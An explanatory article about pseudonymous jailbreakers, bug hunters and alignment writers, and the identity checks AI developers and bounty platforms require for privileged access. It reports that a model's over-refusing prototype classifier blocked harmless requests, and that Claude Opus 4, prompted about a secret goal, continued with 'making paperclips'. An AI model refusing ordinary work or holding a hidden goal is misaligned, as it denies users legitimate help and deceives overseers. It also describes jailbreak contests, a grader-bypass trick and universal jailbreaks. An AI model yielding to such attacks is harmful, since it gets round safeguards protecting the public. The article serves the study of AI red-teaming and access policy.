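# Pseudonymous researchers and identity requirements for access to AI models

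## What does it mean to do AI research under a pseudonym?

Some people who find flaws in AI models work outside the companies that make them and publish only under an online handle. They get models to break their rules, report security holes for money, or write about how models behave. A handle used to be enough for most of this work, but AI developers now ask for a government identity document before they relax a model's safeguards for an individual. In 2026 the two largest bug bounty platforms, which pass outsiders' reports of security flaws to companies that pay for them, began asking for one before a researcher can file a paid report.

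Suppose a bug hunter has reported security flaws under the same handle for eight years. Companies have paid for dozens of her reports, and anyone can look up the record on her profile. She asks an AI model to help confirm that a flaw she has just found is real, and the model refuses because an attacker could send the same request. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* exists for people in her position. Individual bug bounty hunters can apply for the lowest of its three tiers, in which Claude models block less security work. She needs a physical passport or similar photo ID, not a copy, and may also need to take a live selfie. Anthropic also tells applicants to check that links to their bug bounty profiles work and that the name on their evidence matches the person it is verifying, but her evidence is under her handle rather than the name on her passport.

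The platform that pays the researcher has had her tax details for years, but she has never told an AI developer that her pseudonym and legal name belong to the same person.

### Anonymous, pseudonymous, verified

NIST, the US government's standards institute, defines a pseudonym in its *Glossary* of digital identity terms as a name other than a legal name. In *A terminology for talking about privacy by data minimization*, the German privacy researchers Pfitzmann and Hansen (2010) call the person behind a pseudonym its holder, and they sort pseudonyms by who knows the link between pseudonym and holder.

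An anonymous researcher has no lasting name. If she sends a tip from a throwaway account, nobody can connect it with her next one. A pseudonymous researcher keeps one handle, so her contributions add up and she can build a reputation. Pfitzmann and Hansen treat a name used only once as no better than no name. That seems right, because ten throwaway accounts with one good report each are worth much less to their owner than one handle with ten good reports.

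"Pseudonymous" means using a substitute name, which implies less secrecy than people tend to assume. Some pseudonyms are publicly linked to their holders from the start, like phone numbers printed in a directory. Others are like bank account numbers, which the bank can match to a holder but the public cannot. With others, only the holder knows the link. Pseudonyms normally become less secret over time, since people who have learned the link do not unlearn it. Each post under a long-lived handle also gives observers something more to connect with the rest, so the activity that builds a bug hunter's reputation makes her easier to identify.

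A verified pseudonym is a handle whose holder has proved their legal identity to one party but stays unnamed to others. Pfitzmann and Hansen describe a formal version, in which an "identity broker" checks the holder's civil identity and signs a statement that it has proof of that identity and will hand it over under well-defined circumstances. "Identity intermediary" is a broader term for any third party that checks and holds a person's identity and vouches for the handle to others.

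### Who may know the name

The bug hunter can be pseudonymous to some parties and not to others. On HackerOne, for example, one of the two large bounty platforms, how much is known about her identity can differ for almost everyone she deals with.

The public sees a handle. HackerOne's *Vulnerability Disclosure Standards* encourage people who would rather stay anonymous to submit under a pseudonym. The company whose software she tested can make do with the handle too. That company runs a bug bounty program, a standing offer to pay outsiders for valid reports of flaws, and it receives her report. Under the rules in HackerOne's *ID Verification*, the program's staff cannot see her verification status, and they can write to her through a forwarding address that hides her real email. (Verified hackers also get a green badge on their profile, so the status can hardly be much of a secret. The name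 can.)

HackerOne knows who a pseudonymous hacker is, and so does Veriff, which checks her identity document for HackerOne. Whoever pays her has probably known the longest. Jobert Abma of HackerOne told Canada's parliament, in earlier testimony published on openparliament.ca, that the company has to collect tax information to pay hackers. According to Cyber Security News' *HackerOne Requires ID Verification for Bug Bounty Program Submissions*, financial regulation already required identity checks for payment, and HackerOne's new rule adds a check on who may submit a report at all. She must pass the new check under the name on her tax form.

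It is also possible that nobody knows the researcher's real name. A vulnerability disclosure program (VDP) is an open channel for reporting flaws, usually without payment, and neither HackerOne nor its rival Bugcrowd asks for an identity document from people who report through one. If a researcher uses a VDP and takes no money, the paperwork doesn't require her to reveal her name.

HackerOne can keep a bug hunter's name from the companies whose software she probes, but an AI developer that checks her identity directly has more access to it. When Anthropic checks her identity, a vendor called Persona collects and holds the images of her document and face. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, Anthropic sets the rules for that data and can open the records when it needs to, for example to review an appeal. She can therefore be anonymous to a bank whose website she tests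 while using a model from a company that has her as a named customer.

### Four checks that companies call verification

Companies call several procedures "verification", and people who argue about whether researchers should have to be verified often have different procedures in mind.

**Identity verification** matches a person to a government document, usually with a live selfie. The company learns that a real person is behind the account and what her legal name is. It can then limit her to one account and enforce a ban. Bugcrowd said it adopted its rule largely because people were switching accounts to avoid its penalties. Verification does not show anything about her ability or intentions, or whether the eight-year record is hers. To prove that it is, she would have to show that she controls the account that holds it.

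Know your customer (KYC) is a wider procedure from banking, in which a firm checks who a customer is and what risk they pose before serving them. OpenAI screens individual security researchers using a government ID check, KYC checks and signals such as the health of their device, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*.

**Authentication**, or secure login, is how someone demonstrates that she controls the password, hardware key or other authenticator that belongs to an account. OpenAI asks individuals who want fewer cyber refusals to verify their identity and, as a separate step, to register a physical security key. OpenAI can tell from the key that whoever logs in today holds the same device as whoever logged in last month. The key doesn't reveal that person's legal name, and it would work just as well for someone OpenAI knew only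 by a handle. Handles depend on this kind of check. As Pfitzmann and Hansen point out, if the holder of a pseudonym cannot authenticate her messages, somebody else could use the name and damage its reputation.

A **criminal background check** uses a person's legal name to look for a criminal record. It can find only what the authorities have recorded, so someone whose crimes went unnoticed will pass, and it doesn't test skill. HackerOne runs this check separately, for a status called Clear. Bugcrowd's *Verifying Your Identity* exempts researchers who have already passed a background check or a payment check from the new identity check, presumably because those checks established who they were, though a passport scan could hardly replace a background check.

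Researchers can prove their skill without giving a legal name. Node.js, a widely used system for running JavaScript outside the browser, was receiving more poor vulnerability reports than its security team could handle. Its *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports* requires a score of at least 1.0 on Signal, HackerOne's measure of the quality of a hacker's past reports. A good score is decent evidence that the account holder does good work, but it doesn't show whether she also runs five bad accounts or what she would do with a more dangerous tool. The requirement also makes reporting harder for newcomers, because researchers with no Signal score have had to contact Node.js through a chat workspace since February 2026.

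Companies often bundle these checks, which makes it easy to credit the wrong one. A hacker with Clear status on HackerOne, for example, is probably good at her job because HackerOne requires at least $15,000 in lifetime bounties and minimum scores for past reports, not because it also requires a clean criminal record.

### What kinds of access are at stake

Privileged access means any access beyond what an ordinary paying user gets. The table lists the main kinds, along with the ordinary and public channels a researcher can use instead.

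| Kind of access | What the researcher can do | Does she need a verified identity? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary account | Use a released model under its standard safeguards | Usually not, though Anthropic asks some users for a document |
| Vulnerability disclosure program | Report flaws, usually unpaid | Not on HackerOne or Bugcrowd |
| Paid bug bounty, open or by invitation | Report flaws for money | Yes on HackerOne, and in Bugcrowd's managed programs |
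| Reduced safeguards | Get help with sensitive work that the model would otherwise refuse | Yes, at Anthropic and OpenAI |
| Unreleased models, or versions that do not refuse | Test a model before launch, or without its safeguards | The developer chooses its testers and sets the terms |
| Fine-tuning and internals of a closed model | Train the model further, or inspect its workings | The developer decides, and rarely agrees |
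| Open-weight models, including base models | Download, retrain and inspect the model | Usually not |

A base model is a language model that has been trained on large amounts of text but not yet trained to act as an assistant. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its weights, the numbers that make it up, so anyone with the hardware can run it.

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) divide access to closed models into three levels in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. With black-box access, an outsider sends inputs and reads outputs, sometimes including the model's written reasoning. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. With white-box access, which is full access, the outsider can read the activations (the values inside the network as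 it processes an input) and the gradients (how the result would shift if the model's numbers changed), and can fine-tune the model (train it further).

Deeper access to a model is not always more dangerous. Using a "helpful-only" model, a version that does not refuse requests, counts as black-box access, yet Charnock and colleagues imagine a malicious evaluator using one for help with a cyberattack. Grey-box access seems more intrusive, but the worry there is largely commercial, because an outsider can use the word probabilities to work out details of the model's size and design. An evaluator who can fine-tune a model or examine its safety classifiers may learn how to get past them, and that knowledge would be useful to an attacker if it leaked.

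Charnock and colleagues' list of safeguards includes personnel screening and the non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract in which someone promises to keep what she learns confidential. Screening requires knowing who the person is, but an NDA doesn't always. For example, HackerOne's private, invitation-only programs impose strict non-disclosure by default, so the promise can bind a hacker identified only by a handle.

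Some limits on access to AI models apply whether or not a researcher uses a pseudonym. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that outside access depends on the developer's discretion and often stops at black-box queries. Charnock and colleagues note that even the UK's AI Security Institute and the evaluation group Apollo got less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. Most researchers cannot inspect the internals of a closed model, even if they sign their full names.

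NIST tells organizations that they can use anonymous or pseudonymous accounts where a service does not need confidence in a person's real-life identity. It also suggests splitting a service so that the less sensitive functions require less proof. AI developers do roughly this when they leave the ordinary account fairly open but require a document check for access with reduced safeguards. Bounty platforms instead tie the check to payment, so a researcher can report a grave flaw through a vulnerability disclosure program (VDP) without a document but needs one to report a trivial flaw for money. The volume of reports explains this better than the danger of the flaws does, since Bugcrowd introduced its check in response to a flood of low-quality reports, many of them produced with AI.

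### Three groups of researchers

Jailbreakers look for inputs, called jailbreaks, that make a model produce what its safeguards are meant to block. A universal jailbreak works across many different forbidden requests. Much jailbreaking requires only an ordinary account.

Bug bounty hunters look for security flaws in software, including AI products, and some now want to use AI models to do it. Because they are paid, someone nearly always has their legal name.

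Online alignment researchers study whether models behave as their makers intend and publish their findings on forums and social media. Access to base models and model internals is more useful to them than relaxed cyber safeguards. Those who work unpaid may never have had a reason to give anyone their real name.

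## What have pseudonymous jailbreakers contributed to AI safety?

The best-known pseudonymous jailbreaker is Pliny the Liberator, also known as Pliny the Prompter, who posts on X. OpenAI launched its GPT-4o model at around 10:30 a.m. Pacific time on 13 May 2024, and by 2:29 p.m. Pliny had posted a prompt that got past its restrictions. VentureBeat, which interviewed him by direct message, reported that anyone could paste the prompt into ChatGPT and get explicit song lyrics or an attempted diagnosis from an X-ray, until OpenAI patched it. He had already jailbroken models from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft.

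The jailbreaks are the easiest part of his record to check, because he posts them in public and other people can try them. Much of the rest depends on his word. He told VentureBeat that AI companies had contacted him and were impressed, and that he did contract work, some of it red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), but he didn't name a client. He also said he had started jailbreaking about nine months earlier, yet VentureBeat dates the jailbreaking community he founded on the chat platform Discord to May 2023, a year before GPT-4o. The discrepancy is trivial, but nobody can check his employment history to resolve it.

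In February 2025 he fell out with Anthropic over its public challenge to jailbreak a version of Claude. He gave his side in the Latent Space podcast episode *Jailbreaking AGI* (2025), released that December. He had passed about four of the eight levels when the web page stopped giving him new questions, and he found that he could reach the end by resubmitting an old answer. He posted a video and explained what had happened. Anthropic announced that it had fixed the fault and that nobody had won yet, and he was sent back to the first level. He then refused to continue unless Anthropic published the data it was collecting from the unpaid participants. Anthropic added prize money but did not release the data, and he took no further part. The dates in Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) fit this account but don't show that he caused the change. The test opened on 3 February, and the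 prizes appeared on 5 February.

Two months later OpenAI reportedly banned his account and reinstated it the same day. The story appears to rest on his own posts, and OpenAI's reasons for either decision are unclear. The year before, he had told VentureBeat that no provider had ever banned him, though he had received many warnings. Jailbreakers depend on accounts with the companies they embarrass, and those companies can close them. Companies could address this in advance with a safe harbor, a promise not to ban or sue people who test in good faith. Without one, famous jailbreakers probably have a better chance of keeping or regaining access than unknown ones.

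By the end of 2025 Pliny and a colleague known as John V were leading BT6, a collective of 28 hackers that takes on paid security work. Latent Space describes the group as uninterested in any job whose data it can't publish, but John V said in the conversation itself that if a company with a new system insists on secrecy, the group would rather accept than miss the chance to test it. He called the group "open source up until we can't be". The two men described their clients only in general terms.

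The public does not know who Pliny is, and the podcast's producers altered his voice. Whoever pays him probably knows his identity, or at least which colleague or company sends the invoice. A few firms may well have already verified the person behind the most famous pseudonym in jailbreaking.

### The wider community

*Summon a Demon and Bind it* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023) is based on interviews with 28 people who attacked language models. The interviews took place in December 2022 and January 2023, just after ChatGPT appeared, so the findings are dated. The researchers approached the people most active in online discussions and asked each one to suggest others. The video calls averaged a little under an hour, and the interviewers asked participants to attack a model live if they were willing. The researchers then tagged more than 2,000 passages and grouped the tags into themes. This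 method, grounded theory, builds an explanation from what people say. It is useful for identifying motives, but it cannot estimate how common each one is.

Eight of the 28 interviewees had doctorates. Others had finished high school or dropped out of community college. Their employers included Microsoft, Google, several universities and a weed farm. Inie and colleagues listed job titles separately from participants because matching them would have identified people. The researchers knew the interviewees from video calls but did not name them in the results.

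Most of them attacked models in their own time, out of curiosity or for fun. "Does it need a purpose? It's just fun!" one of them said. Many also worried about what would happen if nobody tested these systems in the open. One wanted the public to see that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, did not have his technology under control. Some liked the attention a popular post brought them, and one hoped somebody would hire him. Pliny told VentureBeat that he wanted to show people how little guardrails achieve, and that he intensely dislikes being told he can't do something.

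Inie and colleagues describe red teaming as non-malicious, but their definition of it excludes malice from the start. They also recruited people who shared their jailbreaks openly, and they acknowledge that participants were unlikely to confess to crimes. Their interviews are good evidence that well-meaning jailbreakers exist and decent evidence of what drives them, but can't be used to estimate what share of jailbreakers mean well.

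In the winter of 2022–23, one participant estimated that the jailbreaking scene consisted of perhaps a dozen active people on Twitter. By December 2025, Pliny's Discord server, BASI, had about 40,000 members, according to the podcast Latent Space, although many of them may only read. John V claimed on the podcast that AI security startups copy material from the server for their products. If so, members are contributing to those products without pay, and perhaps without knowing it.

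### What an open test found

Anthropic's February 2025 test is better evidence than people's own accounts of their contributions, because it produced numbers. Anthropic had built constitutional classifiers, which are filters that check a model's inputs and outputs and block dangerous material. A written list of principles defines what is allowed, such as recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas, and Anthropic uses Claude to generate training examples from the list.

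In the week-long test, participants tried to get a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to give detailed answers to eight questions related to chemical weapons. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days, but four entries did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of the four had used a single universal jailbreak for all eight questions and that another was borderline.

It had run an earlier test with invited jailbreakers, who attacked a prototype of the same system through a bug bounty program.

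| | Invited test of the prototype | Public test, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 183 active | 339 |
| Estimated effort | More than 3,000 hours | About 3,700 hours |
| Duration | Two months | One week |
| Questions to answer | 10 | 8 |
| Money | Up to $15,000 offered for a universal jailbreak | $55,000 paid to four entries |
| Universal jailbreaks found | None | One, plus one borderline |

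The invited testers failed and the public succeeded, but the two groups did not face the same problem. The prototype refused far too many harmless requests, and Anthropic had since reworked the system to refuse less, so the public was probably attacking a less strict version. The public also had fewer questions to get through and an automatic grader that showed whether an answer was detailed enough. Anthropic points out that a real attacker would have to find that out by following the instructions. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged during the week, whereas on a live product it could have responded to attacks as they came in.

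Outsiders needed only a week to find a universal jailbreak in a system that had done well in Anthropic's automated tests. Their work was also cheap, since the prizes averaged about $15 per hour of effort and nearly all the participants got nothing.

Pliny took part in Anthropic's jailbreak challenge while the public knew him only by his handle. Anthropic published the results on 13 February and added the winners' names on 18 February, but the names added nothing to the technical findings. It listed five people, including a team of two, under what look like ordinary full names. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* also gives a handle for one of them, Salia Asanova, "aka @saltyn". Neither company says there whether winners could have stayed publicly anonymous. Anthropic referred participants to HackerOne for the reward conditions, so anyone who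 wanted the money probably had to give HackerOne the usual tax details.

Open contests can also produce material for other researchers. In HackAPrompt, a worldwide competition, entrants usually had to make a model output the phrase "I have been PWNED", over ten levels with different constraints. This gave the organisers a large collection of attacks to classify. Inie and colleagues wonder whether the fixed goal influenced the strategies people chose. It probably did, since contestants try to score points, and the winning entries may be a poor guide to what someone with another aim would attempt. HackAPrompt later ran a track with Pliny, who evidently needed no more than his pseudonym to get it. He said on the podcast that his one condition was publication of the data, and that it was met.

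### Did anyone fix the flaws?

A jailbreak makes a model safer only if someone acts on it, and there is little public information about whether anyone does. VentureBeat reported that OpenAI patched the GPT-4o prompt. In the same interview, Pliny claimed that, to his knowledge, nobody had ever fully patched any of his jailbreaks, because retrying a few times or changing a couple of words would get an old one working again. Both statements could be true, since a company can block one wording without fixing the underlying weakness.

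Anthropic wrote that it would use the results of its public test to improve its classifiers, but the fixes it describes in that post are to the test itself. Its automatic grader had declined to grade about 1% of submissions, and 10% on one question, so Anthropic corrected the errors and regraded the two people who had stopped one level short. It calculated that rerunning the grader would have changed the outcome of only 0.26% of submissions. Pliny complained of both false positives and false negatives, and rerunning the submissions the grader had declined would not catch the false positives. Going by Pliny's own account, a web page fix was the repair that most clearly resulted from his efforts.

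The indirect contribution looks larger. When Anthropic generated training examples for its classifiers, it rewrote some of them in the style of known jailbreaks. It then tested the system with 10,000 generated prompts, which included many of the most effective attacks on current models. The classifiers cut the share of these attacks that succeeded against Claude from 86% to 4.4%, but required 23.7% more computing. Anthropic could only imitate jailbreaks that someone had already found. Researchers inside companies and universities find jailbreaks too, but at least some of these probably came from the public scene.

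Inie and colleagues have more direct evidence of this borrowing. They report that a few prolific jailbreakers' accounts and collections became a public resource that model developers also used. One professional red teamer told them that his team had begun with an academic framework for attacking AI systems, but when they turned to language models they started over and did what Twitter users had been doing for the previous six months. His account seems more persuasive than the jailbreakers' own claims, because a professional has little reason to flatter amateurs.

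Pliny and John V also claim to have given an early warning. On the podcast, John V recalled a post in which Pliny predicted that attackers would use AI to coordinate a cyberattack, about eleven months before Anthropic disclosed one. If the dates are right, it was a good forecast. But it doesn't seem to have prevented anything, and John V complained that companies had waited for the attack before reacting.

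### Would named testers have found the same flaws?

In early 2023, formal red teams mostly could not have done the work that pseudonymous jailbreakers did. Inie and colleagues note that such teams barely existed for language models when they did their interviews.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company tested the model's safeguards in the weeks before launch with the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, private organisations and its own staff. Thousands of hours of testing found no universal jailbreak. On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers to comply. The company understood that the government had learned of a way to jailbreak Fable 5.

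Anthropic reviewed a demonstration of the technique and said the jailbroken model had identified only a few minor, already known security flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic had an incentive to play down the problem, but its claim is specific. Thousands of hours of professional testing had therefore not prevented narrower jailbreaks, and Anthropic doubts that any model can currently be made perfectly resistant. The government's letter gave no details of its concern. Without knowing who found the jailbreak, we can't count the episode for or against pseudonymous researchers. It does show that a reported jailbreak can now lead to a product being taken off the market, which gives developers a much stronger reason to want to learn about jailbreaks before anyone else does.

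The better argument for outsiders is that they are numerous and try different things. People can attack a language model with words rather than code. Inie and colleagues cite a user study with 92 participants in which people with no technical training jailbroke models, although those who rated their own knowledge of jailbreaking more highly tended to do better. Pliny said on the podcast that AI companies do not have enough researchers to explore everything a model might do. Only about one in a hundred participants finished Anthropic's public test, and it would have been hard to guess beforehand who would, so letting in more people is a sensible way to get more successes.

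However, this is an argument for open entry, not for pseudonymity. The winners of Anthropic's test were apparently content to appear under their full names, and Pliny's stated objection to the contest was about the data, not about having to identify himself. Handles and open entry tend to go together because organizers have little reason to check identities when anyone can join. They could still let anyone enter and ask the winners for ID, but we can't tell from the evidence here how many good jailbreakers would stay away. It might be very few, though they might include the person at the top of the field, who has kept his name out of public view for years.

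### The dispute over publishing jailbreaks

Pliny often publishes the working prompt, so others can easily verify his claims and copy his methods. Anyone who saw his GPT-4o post could use the prompt in it, including people who could not have come up with it themselves.

Some jailbreakers sell their work. In IT Brew's *Research on AI jailbreakers reveals where they go to sell their wares*, Ryan Aliapoulios of Open Measures, which tracks threats across online platforms, says people discover jailbreaks on the message board 4chan, develop them together on Discord and sell them on Telegram. He adds that they use X for promotion, but calls that his subjective interpretation. He doesn't estimate how much of the trade depends on jailbreaks that hobbyists gave away for free. BASI also teaches newcomers on Discord, but that doesn't mean it supplies the sellers. IT Brew notes that breaking a model's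 rules can be safe and legal, which makes the criminals harder to identify.

Jailbreakers usually reply that publication forces companies to make repairs. Pliny told VentureBeat that responsible red teaming is the best chance of finding harmful weaknesses and patching them before they get out of hand. But he also said that guardrails are fairly pointless and that nobody had ever fully patched his jailbreaks. These positions are hard to reconcile, because publication has not forced much repair if the patches don't work, and guardrails are worth having if they do. Anthropic's drop from 86% to 4.4% suggests that guardrails are worth having, at least against known kinds of attack.

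A participant in the study by Inie and colleagues had a better argument. He wanted developers to know about one type of attack because it had no fix, which made some products unsafe to build at all. This argument holds even if no company ever patches anything. Pliny's contract work follows a similar logic. He said on the podcast that his group advises clients to examine the system around the model, such as what private data an AI agent can reach, before they try to retrain the model. Such warnings may not require a prompt that strangers can paste. A private demonstration would be enough for a company willing to listen, but a company that isn't can more easily ignore a claim that nobody else can reproduce.

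Pliny also argues that guardrails hardly matter to real-world safety, because a seasoned attacker who encounters one will quickly switch to another model. That may be true of seasoned attackers, but a ready-made prompt is most useful to people with less experience.

The harm from publishing a jailbreak depends heavily on what it unlocks. One of the people Inie and colleagues interviewed saw nothing wrong with coaxing something rude out of a chatbot in private. Explicit song lyrics are similar, but information about chemical weapons is far more dangerous. The data that Pliny wanted Anthropic to release would presumably have included detailed answers to the eight questions and working methods for getting more. Anthropic could have removed the answers, but the methods would still have been useful to someone attacking a system with the same weakness.

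Anthropic and Pliny are closer on when to publish findings than their quarrel suggests. Anthropic asked participants in its test to follow its responsible disclosure policy. Such policies are usually meant to give a company time to act before a flaw becomes public. This demands much less than closed bounties, which can require a legal name and a non-disclosure agreement. Pliny said on the podcast that shared data could come out after a delay, and that he saw no problem in keeping it from a direct enemy. He had allowed no such delay with GPT-4o, posting a jailbreak about four hours after the model came out.

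## What have pseudonymous alignment researchers contributed, and what access did they get?

It can take years to learn whether an idea about how models work is any good, whereas anyone can test a jailbreak in a minute. Three pseudonymous writers (nostalgebraist, Gwern, and janus, who posts on X as repligate) have published such ideas for long enough that we can judge some of them. Much of their work appeared on LessWrong, a forum with a long-standing interest in AI risk, and on its more technical offshoot, the Alignment Forum.

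### The logit lens

In 2020 nostalgebraist posted *interpreting GPT*, which showed how to read a language model's intermediate predictions of the next word before it computes the final one. The model was GPT-2, whose weights OpenAI had already published.

GPT-2 handles text as tokens, which are mostly words or parts of words. The largest version turns each token into a vector, a list of 1,600 numbers, and passes it through 48 layers, each of which changes it. After the last layer, the model multiplies the resulting vector h by a matrix Wᵀ to get a score, or logit, for each of the 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities, so the prediction is softmax(hWᵀ).

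The logit lens applies this last step early. nostalgebraist multiplied vectors from the middle of the model by the same matrix and looked at which tokens scored highest. The first layers mostly gave nonsense or crude predictions, such as a word of the right part of speech. The middle layers usually gave a decent prediction, which the later layers refined. After the words "model with 175", where the correct next word was "billion", an intermediate prediction was "million" and the final one was a comma. The lens therefore shows how a model arrives at its prediction even when the prediction is wrong.

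The logit lens works because each layer of GPT-2 adds its changes to the vector it receives, so the numbers in that vector tend to keep their meaning from one layer to the next. nostalgebraist pointed out that a model could do the same computation while rotating the vectors at every layer, which would make the lens's output meaningless.

Readers soon improved the post. nostalgebraist had used a measure called KL divergence to conclude that GPT-2 discards its input almost immediately. Gurkenglas, another pseudonymous user, objected that KL divergence isn't a true distance. Gurkenglas and a user called algon33 suggested comparing each layer with the input as well as the output. In that comparison, the jump away from the input was far smaller. nostalgebraist added the new results below the old ones and credited both users.

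*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) made a more serious correction, reporting that the logit lens failed to give plausible predictions for two other families of open models, BLOOM and GPT-Neo. Even where it seemed to work, the results were hard to interpret, because different layers can represent the same feature differently. This is a milder version of the problem nostalgebraist had described. The tuned lens addresses it by training a small translation for each layer and applying it before the output matrix. On one GPT-Neo model, the tuned lens gave interpretable results before layer 21, while the logit lens gave none.

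The paper cites nostalgebraist by handle and builds directly on the original method. Dozens of later forum posts link to *interpreting GPT*, some as recent as July 2026, though a link doesn't show that anyone used the technique. Bau Lab, a university interpretability group, teaches the technique and attributes it to "an anonymous blog post". That is slightly unfair, since the post is signed with a lasting handle that a student could use to find the author's other writing.

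No developer had to approve any of this. nostalgebraist needed white-box access and got it by downloading GPT-2.

### The character behind the chatbot

Five years later, nostalgebraist's *the void* (2025) examined where a chatbot's personality comes from. A base model continues whatever text it receives, so developers can make one act as an assistant by giving it a transcript in which an assistant answers a user and letting it write the assistant's next line. nostalgebraist argued that developers badly underspecified this assistant character when they first invented it, so the model had to fill in the rest, partly from what people write about AI.

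If that is right, people who write about treacherous AIs may be helping to create them. An Anthropic researcher who comments as evhub agreed with nearly everything in the essay except the idea that such writing has a substantial effect. Another reader defended the idea on narrower grounds, arguing that many characters, including deceptive ones, would behave well throughout training, and that nostalgebraist could be read as claiming only that such writing influences which of them a model ends up with.

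In February 2026 three Anthropic researchers published a closely related theory in *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026). They propose that a model learns to simulate many characters from its training text and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. They claim no originality and list six earlier works that discuss these ideas, including two published under the handles janus (2022) and nostalgebraist (2025). This is the clearest sign that a developer's own researchers take pseudonymous work seriously.

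Marks and colleagues also supply supporting evidence that the essay lacked. When they started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a phrase about not revealing its secret goal, the model continued with "making paperclips", the stock example of a runaway AI's aim. They find it very implausible that Anthropic's later training encouraged this goal, and conclude that the model probably took it from writing about AI. They recommend adding more positive portrayals of AI to training data, which would make little sense if such writing didn't influence models.

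It's less clear how much Marks and his colleagues learned from nostalgebraist. Marks had commented on *the void*, but they say they have found their model useful for several years. They are also unsure how complete the model is.

### janus on simulators

janus's essay "Simulators" appeared in September 2022, shortly before ChatGPT. The blog Astral Codex Ten explains its main point in *janus simulators*. Earlier writers on AI safety had expected an AI to be an agent that pursues its own goal, a genie that carries out orders or an oracle that answers questions. janus argued that GPT-3 was none of these. It was a simulator, which could produce a character with goals (a simulacrum) without having those goals itself.

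The distinction was useful for writing prompts. If a base model only continues documents, you get good work from it by writing the beginning of a document that would continue with good work. To have GPT-3 sort a list, janus made the prompt look like a Python tutorial that demonstrates the sorting function. According to *preface to simulacra and simulators*, the introduction to a collection of janus's essays, prompts of this kind got better results than OpenAI had reported. The preface's writer knows and admires janus, so this account isn't an independent replication.

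Critics on LessWrong objected that predicting text differs from imitating whoever wrote it. Someone can write a list of large numbers and their prime factors by multiplying primes, but a model predicting that list would have to factor each number if it came first, which is much harder. Others found the general picture more convincing than the essay's specific claims. The preface also concedes that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for answers people prefer, undermined some of the framework because it gives chatbots a stable personality. Marks and colleagues kept the idea of simulated characters but gave much more importance to the one that developers train.

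### An error about mode collapse

Two months after "Simulators", janus published *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), based on work done at the company Conjecture. The post described how an OpenAI model, text-davinci-002, had lost much of the variety of the base model. It gave a few answers with high confidence where the base model spread probability across more of them. Some of the experiments asked for random numbers. The post's original title wrongly attributed the loss of variety to RLHF.

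OpenAI had fine-tuned that model on examples that people had written or rated highly, without using RLHF. janus put a correction at the top, changed the title and told readers to substitute "mystery method" wherever the text mentioned RLHF. In a separate post, *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, janus announced the error so that people who had read the original would hear about it. janus also admitted not remembering how the assumption had become unquestioned.

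*RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* then tested whether RLHF was the cause. The loss of variety was stronger in text-davinci-002 than in models trained with RLHF, some of which gave more varied outputs than base models. These results contradicted janus's explanation but not the observations behind it. Gwern's *Generative AI mode collapse* treats the problem as a side effect of both RLHF and instruction tuning, which is a safer description.

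janus handled the mistake about as well as one could hope, and did so under a handle, with no legal name at stake. The reputation attached to the handle was presumably worth protecting. It's hard to see how giving OpenAI a passport would have prevented the error, because OpenAI was unclear with everyone about how it had trained the model. Conjecture, as the employer, presumably knew who janus was.

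### Gwern on scaling

Gwern's best-known contribution to the field is the forecast in his 2020 essay "The Scaling Hypothesis". He argued that existing architectures would keep improving as developers made them larger and trained them on more data with more computing power, and that more sophisticated abilities would emerge without a new theory of intelligence. OpenAI researchers had published measurements of how a model's prediction error falls with scale, but many people doubted that lower error would lead to general ability.

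The forecast has held up well, since later models were far more capable. It is hard to say exactly how well, because developers improved the data and training methods as well as increasing the scale, and OpenAI never published GPT-4's size. Gwern needed no special access to make the argument because he could work from published results.

He did want to experiment with closed models, but in the LessWrong discussion *impressions from base gpt 4*, he explains why he never tried his ideas for fine-tuning GPT-3, such as training it on phonetic spelling to improve its poetry. OpenAI wouldn't say what its fine-tuning service did, and he saw no point in spending hundreds of dollars on an experiment he couldn't interpret. He argues that OpenAI's later service for GPT-4o was also unfit for most research because it apparently used LoRA, a method that saves compute by training a small set of added numbers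 and leaving the original weights unchanged. If a model fine-tuned this way fails at a task, that is only weak evidence about what full training could achieve.

Gwern recommended Llama 3 405B, a large open-weight model, because researchers can retrain it and know what they have done to it. Another commenter calculated that retraining it would take at least about 100 high-end graphics processors. Researchers don't need permission to retrain an open-weight model, but fully retraining a large one can still cost more than a hobbyist can afford.

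### Access to base GPT-4 and Claude Opus 3

Most of this research didn't depend on a developer trusting a particular handle.

| Work | Access it needed | How the researcher got it |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | GPT-2's weights and activations | Downloaded them |
| Scaling essay | Published results | Read them |
| "Simulators" | A base model, GPT-3 | Played the text game AI Dungeon, then got an account on OpenAI's API |
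| Mode collapse | A base model and a fine-tuned one, ideally with word probabilities | Used models on OpenAI's API |
| Notes on base GPT-4 | A base model that OpenAI did not offer publicly | OpenAI granted access on terms it has not published |

janus spent hundreds of hours with GPT-3 and built Loom, a tool that generates several continuations of a text and lets the user choose which to extend. Loom used GPT-3's API, a service that lets programs send text to the model directly.

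Base GPT-4 is the best documented example of special access for someone who uses a pseudonym. OpenAI gave the model to few outsiders. In *impressions from base gpt 4*, janus describes using it and says that OpenAI had not yet given permission to share its outputs. OpenAI evidently controlled publication. The other terms aren't public, so we don't know whether janus signed an agreement, under what name, or whether OpenAI checked an identity document. Using a pseudonym publicly didn't prevent janus from getting access, but OpenAI may have required more than the pseudonym in private.

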